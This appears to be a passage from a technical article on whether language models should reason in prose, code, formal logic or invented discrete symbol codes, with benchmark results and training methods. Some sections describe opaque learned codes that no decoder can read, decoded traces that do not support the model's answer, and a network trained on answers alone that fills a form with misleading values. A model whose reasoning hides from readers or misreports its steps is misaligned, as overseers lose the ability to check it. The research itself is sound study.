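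Zhang and colleagues compared four ordinary language models using CodeAdapt with four related reasoning models, which worked in prose, on eight tasks ranging from spelling correction to competition mathematics. The models using CodeAdapt averaged 66.5 points against 61.9 for the reasoning models, and scored higher in three of the four pairs. They did much better at correcting spelling (70.2 against 57.8) and at writing text that meets exact constraints (53.6 against 39.5). The two approaches tied on logic puzzles, and the reasoning models scored much higher in competition mathematics (71.8 against 48.8).

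Apparently only the CodeAdapt models had an interpreter and worked examples, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the language. Additional tests on two of the models come closer to isolating it. The table shows the two models' averages over the eight tasks.

| Model | Prose | Prose with examples | Code allowed | Code allowed, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 70.1 |
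| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 68.0 |

Giving the models either a code interpreter or examples added 3 to 6 points, while giving them both added 20 to 25. Someone who tested only the interpreter would have concluded that code hardly matters. On a task that requires combining the numbers from 1 to 10 to reach a target, DeepSeek V3 succeeded 22% of the time in prose, 13% with code but no examples, and 72% with both. The examples seem to teach the model when code is useful and how to use it.

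Code can help even when the answer is ordinary text. In one problem, the model had to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a given word. It drafted the paragraph in English, checked the last words in Python, found a mistake and corrected it. Gemini did about 80% of its reasoning on logic puzzles in code, compared with 20% in competition mathematics and 10% on a task about finding unrelated words. It rarely wrote code when a task required reading a story and keeping track of objects.

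### Choosing among formal languages

When a solver does the reasoning, the model has to translate the problem into a language the solver accepts. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compared four such languages on two sets of logic puzzles. Pyke has if-then rules in a layout similar to Python's, and answer set programming (ASP) has more compact rules. The other two are notations for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". One is used by the Python library NLTK, and the other is a more general notation that a parser converts into NLTK's.

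Overall accuracy is the product of two rates:

share correct = share that the solver can run × share correct among those

Averaged over seven models and eight prompt styles, accuracy was 46% with Pyke, 54% with ASP, 60% with NLTK's notation and 65% with the general notation. The last two use the same solver, so the solver's reasoning ability can't explain the difference. But each average has a standard error of almost 3 points, so that difference may be due to chance. The ranking also varied by model. ASP was the worst of the four for Llama-8B and the best for DeepSeek-R1.

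Some of these differences come from how much the model is allowed to write. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 scored 48% with ASP and 21% with the general logic notation. With a limit ten times as high, it scored 89% and 85%. The short limit cut off many of its answers, so testing only at that limit would have shown a large advantage for ASP that mostly disappears with a higher limit.

The strongest models did not clearly need a formal language. On the easier set of puzzles, DeepSeek-V3 scored 99.8% in prose and 100% in its best logic result. The comparison also favoured logic, because each notation's best score was chosen from 16 results and the prose score from only two.

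Names made a larger difference than the choice between Pyke and ASP in an earlier study, Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, which used GPT-4o-mini. The figures below are for ProntoQA, the puzzles about invented categories, where guessing gives 50%. Beiser and Penz changed only the worked example in the prompt:

| Example translation into ASP | Solver could run it | Correct when run | Correct overall |
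|---|---|---|---|
| Categories called p1, p2, p3 | 86.0% | 49.3% | 42.4% |
| Categories keep their names | 90.4% | 77.9% | 70.4% |
| Names, marked as code | 91.8% | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| Names, marked as code, with comments | 97.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |

With labels like p1, most translations ran, but their answers were no better than guesses. Names and comments mainly helped the model translate the meaning correctly, and helped less with the grammar. Results with Pyke rose similarly, from 42% to 91%. A study that gave one language meaningful names and another arbitrary labels could therefore produce almost any ranking.

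Among programming languages, too, the best choice depends on the task. *Python is Not Always the Best Choice* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of ChatGPT by having it write programs in five languages. Average accuracy was between 69% and 71% for every language, but on questions about dates, R and JavaScript both reached 55%, while Python reached 47%.

### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

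A question about dates shows how a mistranslation can go unnoticed. Today is the last day of the first quarter of 2008, and the question asks for the date one year earlier. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model's Python solution treats a year as 365 days, roughly like this:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
today = date(2008, 3, 31)
print(today - timedelta(days=365))
```

The program runs without an error and prints 2007-04-01. The right answer is 31 March 2007, because 2008 was a leap year and 29 February falls in between. Python subtracted 365 days correctly, so this is a translation error. If a model simulated the same program and miscounted the days, that would be an executor error. The miscount might produce the right date by accident, which is one way to get the rare successes that Tong and colleagues measured as r.

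Logic has the same problem. Suppose Wren is a tumpus, each tumpus is a wumpus, and no wumpus is metallic. A model that reverses the second statement might write this in ASP:

```
tumpus(wren).
tumpus(X) :- wumpus(X).
-metallic(X) :- wumpus(X).
```

The middle line means that each wumpus is a tumpus. The solver accepts all three lines but can no longer prove that Wren isn't metallic. If the test counts unprovable statements as false, the system confidently gives the wrong answer.

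Errors like these are common. Among the programs that failed in Tong and colleagues' experiment, 70% ran to the end and returned a wrong answer, while 9% had syntax errors, 12% crashed and 9% ran out of time. Sending error messages back to the model so that it can try again would therefore miss most failures. Writing the solution in several languages can catch some of them, because a mistake like the 365-day year is easier to make in Python than in R, where the program can subtract a year directly. When Luo and colleagues took a vote among programs in five languages, ChatGPT's average accuracy was 77%, compared with 74% for five attempts in the best single language.

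### Prose and formal proof in mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in prose for other mathematicians or in a formal language for a computer to check. AI developers have tried both. Their results show how prose and formal language can be used for different parts of the work, though they don't come from controlled experiments.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs directly in Lean. After people translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together, the four solutions earned a silver-medal score. Some took days. Because Lean rejects any invalid step, such a system can learn from its own attempts without a person grading them. In a Lean community (2025) forum discussion, Justin Asher describes how research groups used to translate many problems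 into Lean automatically and then train systems to search for proofs, much as AlphaZero learned to play Go.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores by writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the time limit for human contestants. OpenAI's model solved five problems and gave no answer to the sixth. Two members of its team told Scientific American that giving no answer was progress, since models often invent an answer when they don't have one.

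The models, their training and the problems had all changed along with the language, so this doesn't prove that prose is better for finding proofs. Prose may have succeeded partly because far more mathematics exists in prose than in Lean. Prose also lets a model sketch an idea before settling every detail, while one wrong symbol usually makes a Lean proof fail, as Zhou and Li's replacement experiment showed.

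Reasoning written in prose is hard to check. Experts can grade solutions to six olympiad problems, but solutions to research problems take them much longer. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

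By August 2026, OpenAI was using prose to find proofs and Lean to check them. An internal version of its Astra model produced arguments for ten open problems, and people worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the published files contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a gap Lean accepts without proof.

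A proof without gaps can still be a proof of the wrong statement. For natural numbers, Lean defines subtraction so that the result never goes below zero. It therefore accepts this line:

```
example : (3 : Nat) - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

Someone who formalises a claim about ordinary subtraction in this way may prove a different claim from the one in the prose. Lean checks every step of the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the manuscript. A person has to compare the statement and the definitions it relies on with the prose. For a difficult theorem, this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

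Translating a proof into Lean also takes time, though less than finding the proof did in the one case with published figures. OpenAI said its model spent 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours formalising and checking it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

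On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version; the others were available only in prose.

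OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding it, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. Lean would normally catch an error of this kind, so the faulty argument had probably not gone through it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is concerned about those without a Lean version.

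These cases can't show how error rates in prose and Lean compare, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and some kinds of mathematics are easier to formalise than others. They also show that a correct proof may not help a reader much. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean file could settle whether that result is true, but the colleague would still need readable prose to understand the idea behind it.

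### Running a fair comparison

Suppose a hospital wants a system that plans nurses' shifts and needs to know whether the model should reason in prose, Python or logic. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. Collect real requests, including vague ones such as "avoid too many nights in a row". A test made only of exact rules would favour code and logic, because nobody would have to decide what "too many" means. Keep a separate set for writing the prompts.

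2. Have the model solve each request in prose. Then have it write a program, work through that program itself, and run the identical program in Python. Do the same with logical formulas and a solver. When the model acts as executor, let it write down intermediate results, since otherwise the test repeats the handicap that Codex had.

3. No interpreter can run English, so one combination is missing. A partial substitute is to let the model use a calculator while it reasons in prose. If that closes most of the gap with Python, the prose was adequate and the model's arithmetic was the problem.

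4. Spend equal effort on every language. Each should have the same number of worked examples, meaningful names, and enough tokens for the model to finish. Try several prompts per language and compare the averages, because the best of many attempts will look good by luck alone.

5. Divide by the same number of requests in every condition. An answer that the grading program can't read counts as a failure of the whole system, but it should also appear separately, because it may only take a small change in formatting to fix.

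6. Use enough requests. If d is the share of requests that exactly one of two methods gets right, and δ is the difference in accuracy worth detecting, a paired test needs about 7.8 d/δ² requests to have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. With d = 0.1, a difference of 5 points takes about 310 requests and a difference of 2 points about 2,000.

7. Have someone write correct programs and formulas for a few dozen requests. If the interpreter or solver gives the right schedule with these but not with the model's own versions, the errors lie in translation. If it fails on the correct versions too, the limit is the executor or the time allowed.

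8. Read a sample of the wrong schedules that came with no error message. The program may, for example, have allowed each nurse seven shifts per calendar week when the rule was at most five in any seven days, and only someone who knows the rule would notice.

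## Training a model to write discrete steps, including codes of its own

The model has to learn to write in whichever language its builder chooses, but gradient descent can't carry information about an error in the answer back through the choice of a token. Suppose the model picks the token with the highest score, and the scores are 3 for "120", 2 for "140" and 0 for "the". Raising the first score to 3.01 changes neither the choice nor the answer, so the derivative is zero. The same is true for nearly every set of scores, including those where the model picks the wrong token, so the derivative doesn't show how to change the choice to reduce the error.

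Choosing a discrete symbol has no gradient, and developers have four main ways to train a model despite this. They can supply the symbols, reward whole attempts, treat the choice as if it had a gradient, or replace it with a continuous approximation that does.

### Copying traces that already exist

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data fix every symbol in advance, so the model makes no choice that a gradient would have to pass through. For a question x with a given trace z and answer y, training reduces

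L = −Σ_t log p(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_{t−1}) − log p(y | x, z)

where z_t is the symbol at position t. The derivative of this loss with respect to a token's score is simply the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the token in the data. If the worked solution has "120", the derivatives for the three tokens are about −0.29, 0.26 and 0.04. A training step then raises the score of "120" and lowers the other two.

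This works well when good traces already exist in the right language, as they do for English and Python. But it can't go beyond those traces. The model learns to reproduce weak solutions along with strong ones, and there are no traces to learn from in a code that doesn't exist yet.

### Rewarding whole attempts

The score-function estimator, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, needs no example traces. The model writes its own trace and receives a reward R(z). Training tries to raise the expected reward J = Σ_z p(z|x) R(z). Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

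∇J = Σ_z p(z|x) R(z) ∇ log p(z|x)

The expected reward is an average over traces that the model itself writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling a few. The gradient passes only through the probabilities, which change smoothly with the model's scores. The reward can come from any source, including a Python interpreter or a person.

Suppose the reward is 1 for "120" and 0 for the other two tokens. The model samples "120" about 71% of the time, and the estimated derivative for its score is then 0.29. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average is 0.21, which is exactly the derivative of the expected reward, but no single sample gives that value. In a trace of a thousand tokens, one reward multiplies the gradient of every token, and the estimate can be very noisy.

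Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the reward doesn't change the average update, because ∇ log p averages to zero over the model's own samples, but it can greatly reduce the noise. Adding 10 to every reward, for example, would leave the best trace unchanged but make individual updates about ten times as large. Subtracting a baseline of 10 would undo that.

With a fixed executor and a reward of 1 for correct answers, J is p(y|x), the probability of answering correctly. The estimator then points in the same direction as the earlier formula for end-to-end training, but its length is multiplied by p(y|x). A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has little influence on training.

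### Four attempts at the car problem

Group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from several attempts at the same problem. The advantage of attempt k is

A_k = (R_k − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model tries the car problem four times:

| Attempt | What the trace contains | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
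|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right equation and the right arithmetic | 120 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | An equation that omits the rest at B | 137.1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | The right equation, then a slip in the last division | 12 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A false claim that the average speed is 70 km/h, then the right equation | 120 | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are ±1. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gives about ±0.87.) The update then adds up

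(1/4) Σ_k A_k Σ_t ∇ log p(z_{k,t} | x, z_{k,1}, …, z_{k,t−1})

A_k has no index t, so every symbol in an attempt receives the same credit, regardless of its content. The right equation in attempt 3 gets −1 because of a later slip, and the false claim in attempt 4 gets +1. The same credit can still change tokens' scores by different amounts. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.99, its score moves only 1% as far as the credit would allow, compared with 50% for a token with a probability of 0.5.

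Training can still separate good steps from bad ones over many groups, because traces with the right equation succeed more often. A sentence with no effect on the answer gets about as much positive credit as negative, so its average credit is close to zero. What the symbols mean to a reader doesn't affect this process, just as what the weights mean to a reader doesn't affect end-to-end training.

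A group whose attempts all succeed or all fail provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Full versions of the method also limit how much one update can change the probabilities and penalise the model for moving far from its starting point.

### Passing a gradient through the choice

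When the executor is itself a neural network, a developer can use its gradient instead of a single reward. The straight-through estimator makes the discrete choice on the way forward and ignores it on the way back. In symbols, the network passes on

h_st = h + sg[c − h]

where h is the original vector, c is the symbol's vector, and sg marks a quantity that the software treats as constant when it computes gradients. The value of this expression is c, but its derivative with respect to h is 1.

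The resulting gradient is biased, as a one-number example shows. Let h = 0.4, let the only permitted values be 0 and 1, and let the error be (c − 0.8)². Rounding h gives c = 0, with an error of 0.64. The derivative with respect to c is −1.6, so a training step of size 0.1 moves h up to 0.56. This rounds to 1, and the error drops to 0.04. But the derivative there is 0.4, because 1 is above 0.8, so the next two steps move h down to 0.52 and then 0.48, which rounds to 0 again. Training keeps switching between 0 and 1, even though 1 gives the lower error.

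The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the choice with a weighted mixture. It relies on a convenient fact about random numbers of the form g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. If one such number is added to each score, the token with the highest total is an exact sample from the softmax probabilities. The relaxation turns these totals into weights:

w_v = exp((s_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((s_u + g_u)/τ)

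Adding random numbers of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3 to scores of 3, 2 and 0 gives totals of 3.2, 2.9 and −0.3. At τ = 1 the weights are about 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02. At τ = 0.1 they are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The next step receives the weighted average of the three embeddings, which varies smoothly with the scores.

A high τ gives useful gradients, but the executor learns from blends that it will never receive in real use, and the exact weights can carry information that a symbol couldn't. A low τ brings training closer to real use but makes the gradients erratic. Each blend also depends on the one before it, so training has to compute the steps of a long trace in order, as it does for Coconut.

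| Method | What it needs | Is the gradient right on average? | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example traces | Yes, for copying them | English, Python, or any code with existing examples |
| Score function | A reward for each attempt | Yes, but noisy | Long traces, or an executor that is a program or a person |
| Straight-through | An executor that returns gradients | No | Codebooks inside a network |
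| Gumbel-softmax | An executor that returns gradients, and a modest vocabulary | Only for the softened system | Short messages between networks |

### Turning worked solutions into symbols

Vector quantisation can produce example traces in a new code by compressing existing solutions into symbols. The model then learns the code by copying these traces.

1. Encode. A network reads a stretch of the written solution and outputs a vector, for example h = (0.9, 0.2).
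2. Take the nearest codebook entry. If the entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), their distances from h are about 0.22, 1.20 and 1.91. The first is nearest, so the stretch of text becomes symbol 1.
3. Decode. A second network receives (1, 0) in place of (0.9, 0.2) and tries to reproduce the text.

Training reduces the sum of three terms:

reconstruction error + ‖sg[h] − c‖² + β‖h − sg[c]‖²

The second term moves the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output. The third term, the commitment loss, is weighted by β and moves the encoder's output towards the entry. The reconstruction error reaches the encoder through the straight-through estimator. In the one-number example above, with the permitted values held at 0 and 1, a commitment loss with β = 1 stops the oscillation, and h settles at 0.8, which always rounds to 1.

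In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) encoded every 16 text tokens as one of 1,024 symbols. One symbol carries 10 bits, far less than 16 tokens of mathematics usually hold, so the decoder can't restore the exact words, even though it also receives a summary of the question. They then replaced the first part of each worked solution with symbols, left the rest in English, and fine-tuned Llama models on these mixed solutions. The replaced part varied randomly in length across examples, up to 256 tokens, so a solution began with at most 16 symbols.

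Replacing only part of the English solution worked much better than replacing all of it. When Su and colleagues replaced the whole solution with new symbols, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 15.0% on seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 37.9% for partial replacement and 9.6% for direct answers. Replacing the whole solution gradually, over eight rounds of training, raised the average only to 15.8%. The researchers suggest that the remaining words help the model connect the new symbols with what it has already learned.

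Discrete Latent Reasoning, the method in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replaces the whole written solution with discrete symbols. It renders about a million written solutions as images and compresses them with a network built for reading documents. A solution of up to 2,048 text tokens becomes at most 256 vectors, and each vector is replaced by the nearest entry in a codebook of 10,000 symbols. Training updates an entry only when it is the nearest to some vector, so many entries can go unused. To prevent this, the method chooses the initial entries by clustering and adds random noise to each vector before looking up its nearest entry.

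The language model then learns the code in three stages. First, its parameters stay frozen while small connecting layers learn to translate between the codebook's vectors and the model's. Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the symbols and an answer. Finally, group-relative reinforcement learning trains it further, using 32 attempts per problem.

### Starting from random strings

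Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the method of Ramji and colleagues that produced the string for the car problem, has no encoder or decoder. Its 64 new symbols mean nothing at first, and the model has to learn to use them.

Each training example puts the question, the written solution, a string of symbols and the answer in one sequence. A mask controls which earlier positions each part can attend to:

| | Question | Written solution | Symbols | Answer |
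|---|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol can attend to | Yes | Yes | Earlier ones | No |
| An answer token can attend to | Yes | No | All | Earlier ones |

Information from the written solution can therefore reach the answer only through the positions of the symbols. In the first round the symbols are random, and solutions with more steps or longer steps get more of them. In later rounds the model writes the symbols itself after reading the solution.

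In the second phase of each round, the model sees only the question, not the written solution, and writes a string that training pairs with the correct answer. After three rounds, training switches to group-relative reinforcement learning. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scores each response from 0 to 10 on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, so the reward does not assess what the symbols mean. Every symbol and word in the response receives the same advantage.

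The preparation matters because, in two studies, reinforcement learning improved a code that the model could already use but did not create a useful one. When Ramji and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its 82.4% before any training. The same pattern is stronger in Discrete Latent Reasoning, where a 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% on the paper's version of GSM8K after all the stages and 21.4% without supervised fine-tuning.

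### Accuracy and tokens saved

| | Token Assorted (February 2025) | Abstract Chain-of-Thought (April 2026) | Discrete Latent Reasoning (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the symbols | Compressed text | New tokens with random vectors | Compressed images of text |
| Number of symbols | 1,024 | 64 | 10,000 |
| Training of the language model | Fine-tuning on mixed traces | Three warm-up rounds, then reinforcement learning | Alignment, fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
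| Model and test | Llama 3.1 8B, seven sets | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 |
| Accuracy with the code | 37.9% | 90.8% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy with written steps | 33.4% | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| Average tokens with the code | 514 | 144 | 30 (reasoning only) |
| Average tokens with written steps | 579 | 1,671 | 311 (reasoning only) |
| Can a decoder turn it back into text? | Yes, approximately | No | Yes, with errors |

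Of the three, only Token Assorted beat written steps on average, which it did with its 8B model. It also saved the fewest tokens, about 11% for that model and 17% across three model sizes. Part of the gain is probably luck, because the largest improvement, 13.3 points, is on a Chinese exam with only 30 questions and amounts to four more correct answers. Without that exam, the 8B model's average gain falls from 4.5 points to 3.0.

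Ramji and colleagues claim to use up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure matches 1,671 divided by 144, the token counts on MATH-500, but both counts include the response as well as the reasoning. On the other tests with the same model, the ratio ranges from 2.2 to 7.9. The saving on MATH-500 is also smaller when the comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on answers without the written reasoning, which used 394 tokens and scored 85.8%. With the code, the model used 2.7 times fewer tokens than that version and scored 5 points higher. Ramji and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' own reasoning mode for these tests.

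The response after the code can contain reasoning in English. In one example, a model writes its symbols, then solves a triangle problem by naming Heron's formula and computing the area and height. This is clearest on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, where Qwen3-8B generated an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. The method allows at most 128 symbols, so more than 96% of those tokens were ordinary text. Accuracy was 24.4% with the code and 23.3% before training, a difference of less than one problem in 30.

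This helps explain why Discrete Latent Reasoning lost 15 points on MATH-500 and Abstract Chain-of-Thought lost only two. A model trained with Discrete Latent Reasoning goes straight from its symbols to the answer, so the symbols must encode all of its intermediate reasoning. It also learned from only about 12,000 competition problems, while Ramji and colleagues used 600,000 examples for their warm-up. The written-steps model that Discrete Latent Reasoning was compared with had no reinforcement learning, so the code's disadvantage may be larger than 15 points.

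The contribution of the symbols themselves is harder to judge. Ramji and colleagues also tested a method that gradually removes the written steps without replacing them. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 88.6% with this method and 88.0% with the learned code before reinforcement learning, using about 170 tokens in both cases. Across four models and three tests, the code scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, which suggests a real but small benefit.

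Some of these results also bear on the choice between symbols and vectors. On the ProsQA puzzles, where Coconut reached 97.0% with GPT-2, Su and colleagues reached 96.2% with the same model and discrete symbols, so this kind of search doesn't require continuous steps. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* compares its discrete code with Render-of-Thought, which also uses images of written solutions but keeps the vectors continuous. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the code scored 5.4, 2.2 and 2.0 points higher on MATH-500 at three model sizes. Reinforcement learning then added up to 14 points to the code's score. A model that samples symbols assigns each one a probability, so standard reinforcement learning applies to it without modification. The ability to use standard reinforcement learning may be a larger practical advantage of discrete steps than the lead of 2 to 5 points after fine-tuning.

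### How much passes through the symbols

Ramji and colleagues describe their mask as an information bottleneck. They state the limit as

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

Here X is the question, C the written solution, Z the string of symbols, Y the answer, and H the hidden states at the symbols' positions. I(C; Y | X, Z) measures how much information the solution gives about the answer once the question and the symbols are known. It would be zero if the symbols were the only link between the solution and the answer. The inequality bounds it by the information in the hidden states, so the channel during the warm-up can carry more information than the symbols alone.

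In the first round, the symbols are random, so only their count can carry information about the solution. But the network can copy parts of the solution into the hidden states at those positions and use them to produce the answer. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, while a choice among 64 symbols carries only 6 bits.

When the trained model is in use, it has no written solution to copy, and its hidden states depend only on the question and the symbols so far. These states can still hold the results of calculations that the symbols don't record, as the hidden states at filler dots do. For example, the model might calculate the distance in the car problem at the position of "AE" and read it from there later, even if "AE" has no connection with 120.

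One test supports the view that the symbols are more than filler. Ramji and colleagues repeated the training with codebooks of 1 to 512 symbols. With only one symbol, strings can differ only in length. Scores rose as the codebook grew towards 64 symbols, then levelled off or fell slightly. Since the maximum length was the same each time, extra positions alone don't explain the improvement.

Shuffling the symbols after the model had written them reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, and keeping only the first 32 symbols reduced it to 84.6%. Shuffling the lines of written solutions reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6%. The drops show that the string of symbols affects the answer, but a shuffled or shortened string is also unlike anything the model saw in training, which alone could cause mistakes. None of the ablations replaces the symbols with others, such as a well-formed string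 from a different problem.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) swapped Coconut's vectors between questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Accuracy stayed stable and few answers changed, whereas swapping written chains of thought changed many more. The vectors may have mattered so little partly because steps hardly help on much of MMLU, but the written steps did influence answers on the same test. Coconut's vectors are continuous, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a learned code, but it shows that a model can produce intermediate steps that have little effect on its answers.

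### Turning a code back into text

On a question about pizzas, the decoder for Discrete Latent Reasoning correctly gives 10 × 9 = 90 slices and 90 / 2 = 45, but then wrongly gives 45 as the number of people at the party. The errors can be more serious. In another problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and its 2,256,855 lemons a year sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years the tree takes to start earning money. The decoded trace multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies by 12. The model's answer is 1, which is correct but doesn't follow from those steps.

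*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* treats this as noise in the decoder and says the symbols preserve the underlying logic. The example fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the model reached the answer without using the steps the symbols encode. The decoder learned to reproduce the original written solutions, and its training never compared its output with the language model's computation.

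The reinforcement learning stage does reward meaningful symbols to some extent. A separate language model receives the question and the decoded text, and the attempt gets extra reward if that model answers correctly. Adding this reward raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3% on the version of GSM8K tested and had smaller effects elsewhere. Because the separate model also has the question, it might answer an easy problem correctly even if the decoded text is useless. The extra reward is combined with the others into one number per attempt, so here too every symbol gets the same credit.

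Abstract Chain-of-Thought has no decoder, and its symbols don't correspond to particular stretches of text that a decoder could learn to reproduce. In a later post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo wrote that an analysis of the added risk of misuse should inform how such systems are deployed.

### Whether invented codes become compositional

A code is compositional if the meaning of a string follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. One symbol might stand for division wherever it appears, for example, and a reader could learn the code piece by piece. Ramji and colleagues see signs of compositionality in how often their model uses each symbol. After reinforcement learning, symbol F was far more common than the others, and the frequencies roughly followed a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. In the simplest version of that law, the second most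 common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

A power law is weak evidence of meaning. Randomly typed letters and spaces also produce "words" with roughly this distribution. Reinforcement learning could produce it too, because a symbol that happens to be common in successful attempts becomes more common. Uneven use also reduces the information each symbol carries, from 6 bits to an average of about 4.9 if 64 symbols followed the simplest power law exactly. The drop in accuracy after shuffling is not much better evidence of meaning, since a password also stops working when its characters are in the wrong order.

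In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel studied the same question with small networks that had to invent a language to cooperate. The networks controlled simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks. An agent might be given the goal of getting another agent to the red landmark, but it could only send abstract symbols. The agents were trained using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation and developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents, which they combined into short messages. However, the training also rewarded them for using symbols that were already popular, which kept the vocabulary small.

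Satwik Kottur and colleagues showed the importance of such restrictions in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One network saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible objects. A second network had to identify two of the three properties by exchanging symbols with the first over two rounds. The researchers trained both networks with REINFORCE. When each network had 64 symbols available, the pair solved the training problems, but the first network could give every object its own label. The resulting code worked poorly for objects that had not appeared in training.

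Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary to three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, but the answering network could still split an arbitrary label across its two replies. A compositional code emerged when they allowed only four answer symbols and erased that network's memory between rounds. Each symbol then had to mean the same thing in either round, and the networks did much better on unfamiliar objects.

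A language model with a learned code has neither restriction. Abstract Chain-of-Thought allows strings of up to 128 symbols, and the key-value cache keeps the hidden states from every earlier position, so a symbol can mean one thing early in a string and another later. One could test for compositionality directly by training the code on problems about travel times and problems about rest stops, but none that combine the two. If the model then solved the car problem with the symbols it used for each part separately, that would be much better evidence of compositionality than a power law.

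## Fixing the meaning of the steps in advance or training end to end

Suppose a solver for travel problems accepts a form with three numbers: the speed out, the speed back and the total time. For the car problem, a network that fills in the form correctly writes 60, 80 and 4. The solver then returns the wrong distance, 137.1 km, because the form has no field for the rest at B. If a developer trains the network only on final answers, it can learn to write 3.5 in the third field instead. The solver returns the right distance, 120 km, but anyone who reads the form will think the trip took three and a half hours.

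The developer can hold each field to its stated meaning and accept some wrong answers, or let training change what the fields mean. This trade-off is hard to measure in a learned code because nobody knows what its symbols should be. It is much easier when people have chosen the intermediate variables and labelled their correct values.

### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed set of properties that people understand, called concepts, and then predicts the answer from those alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built such models for two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. The second was to identify 200 species of bird in photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black.

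Let g be the network that turns an input x into concepts, and f the network that turns concepts into an answer. Each training example contains the input, the correct answer y and the correct concepts c. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f learns to predict the answer from the correct concepts. Only in use does f receive g's predictions.
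- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- **Joint:** both networks learn together by reducing a weighted sum of errors.

The joint loss is

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

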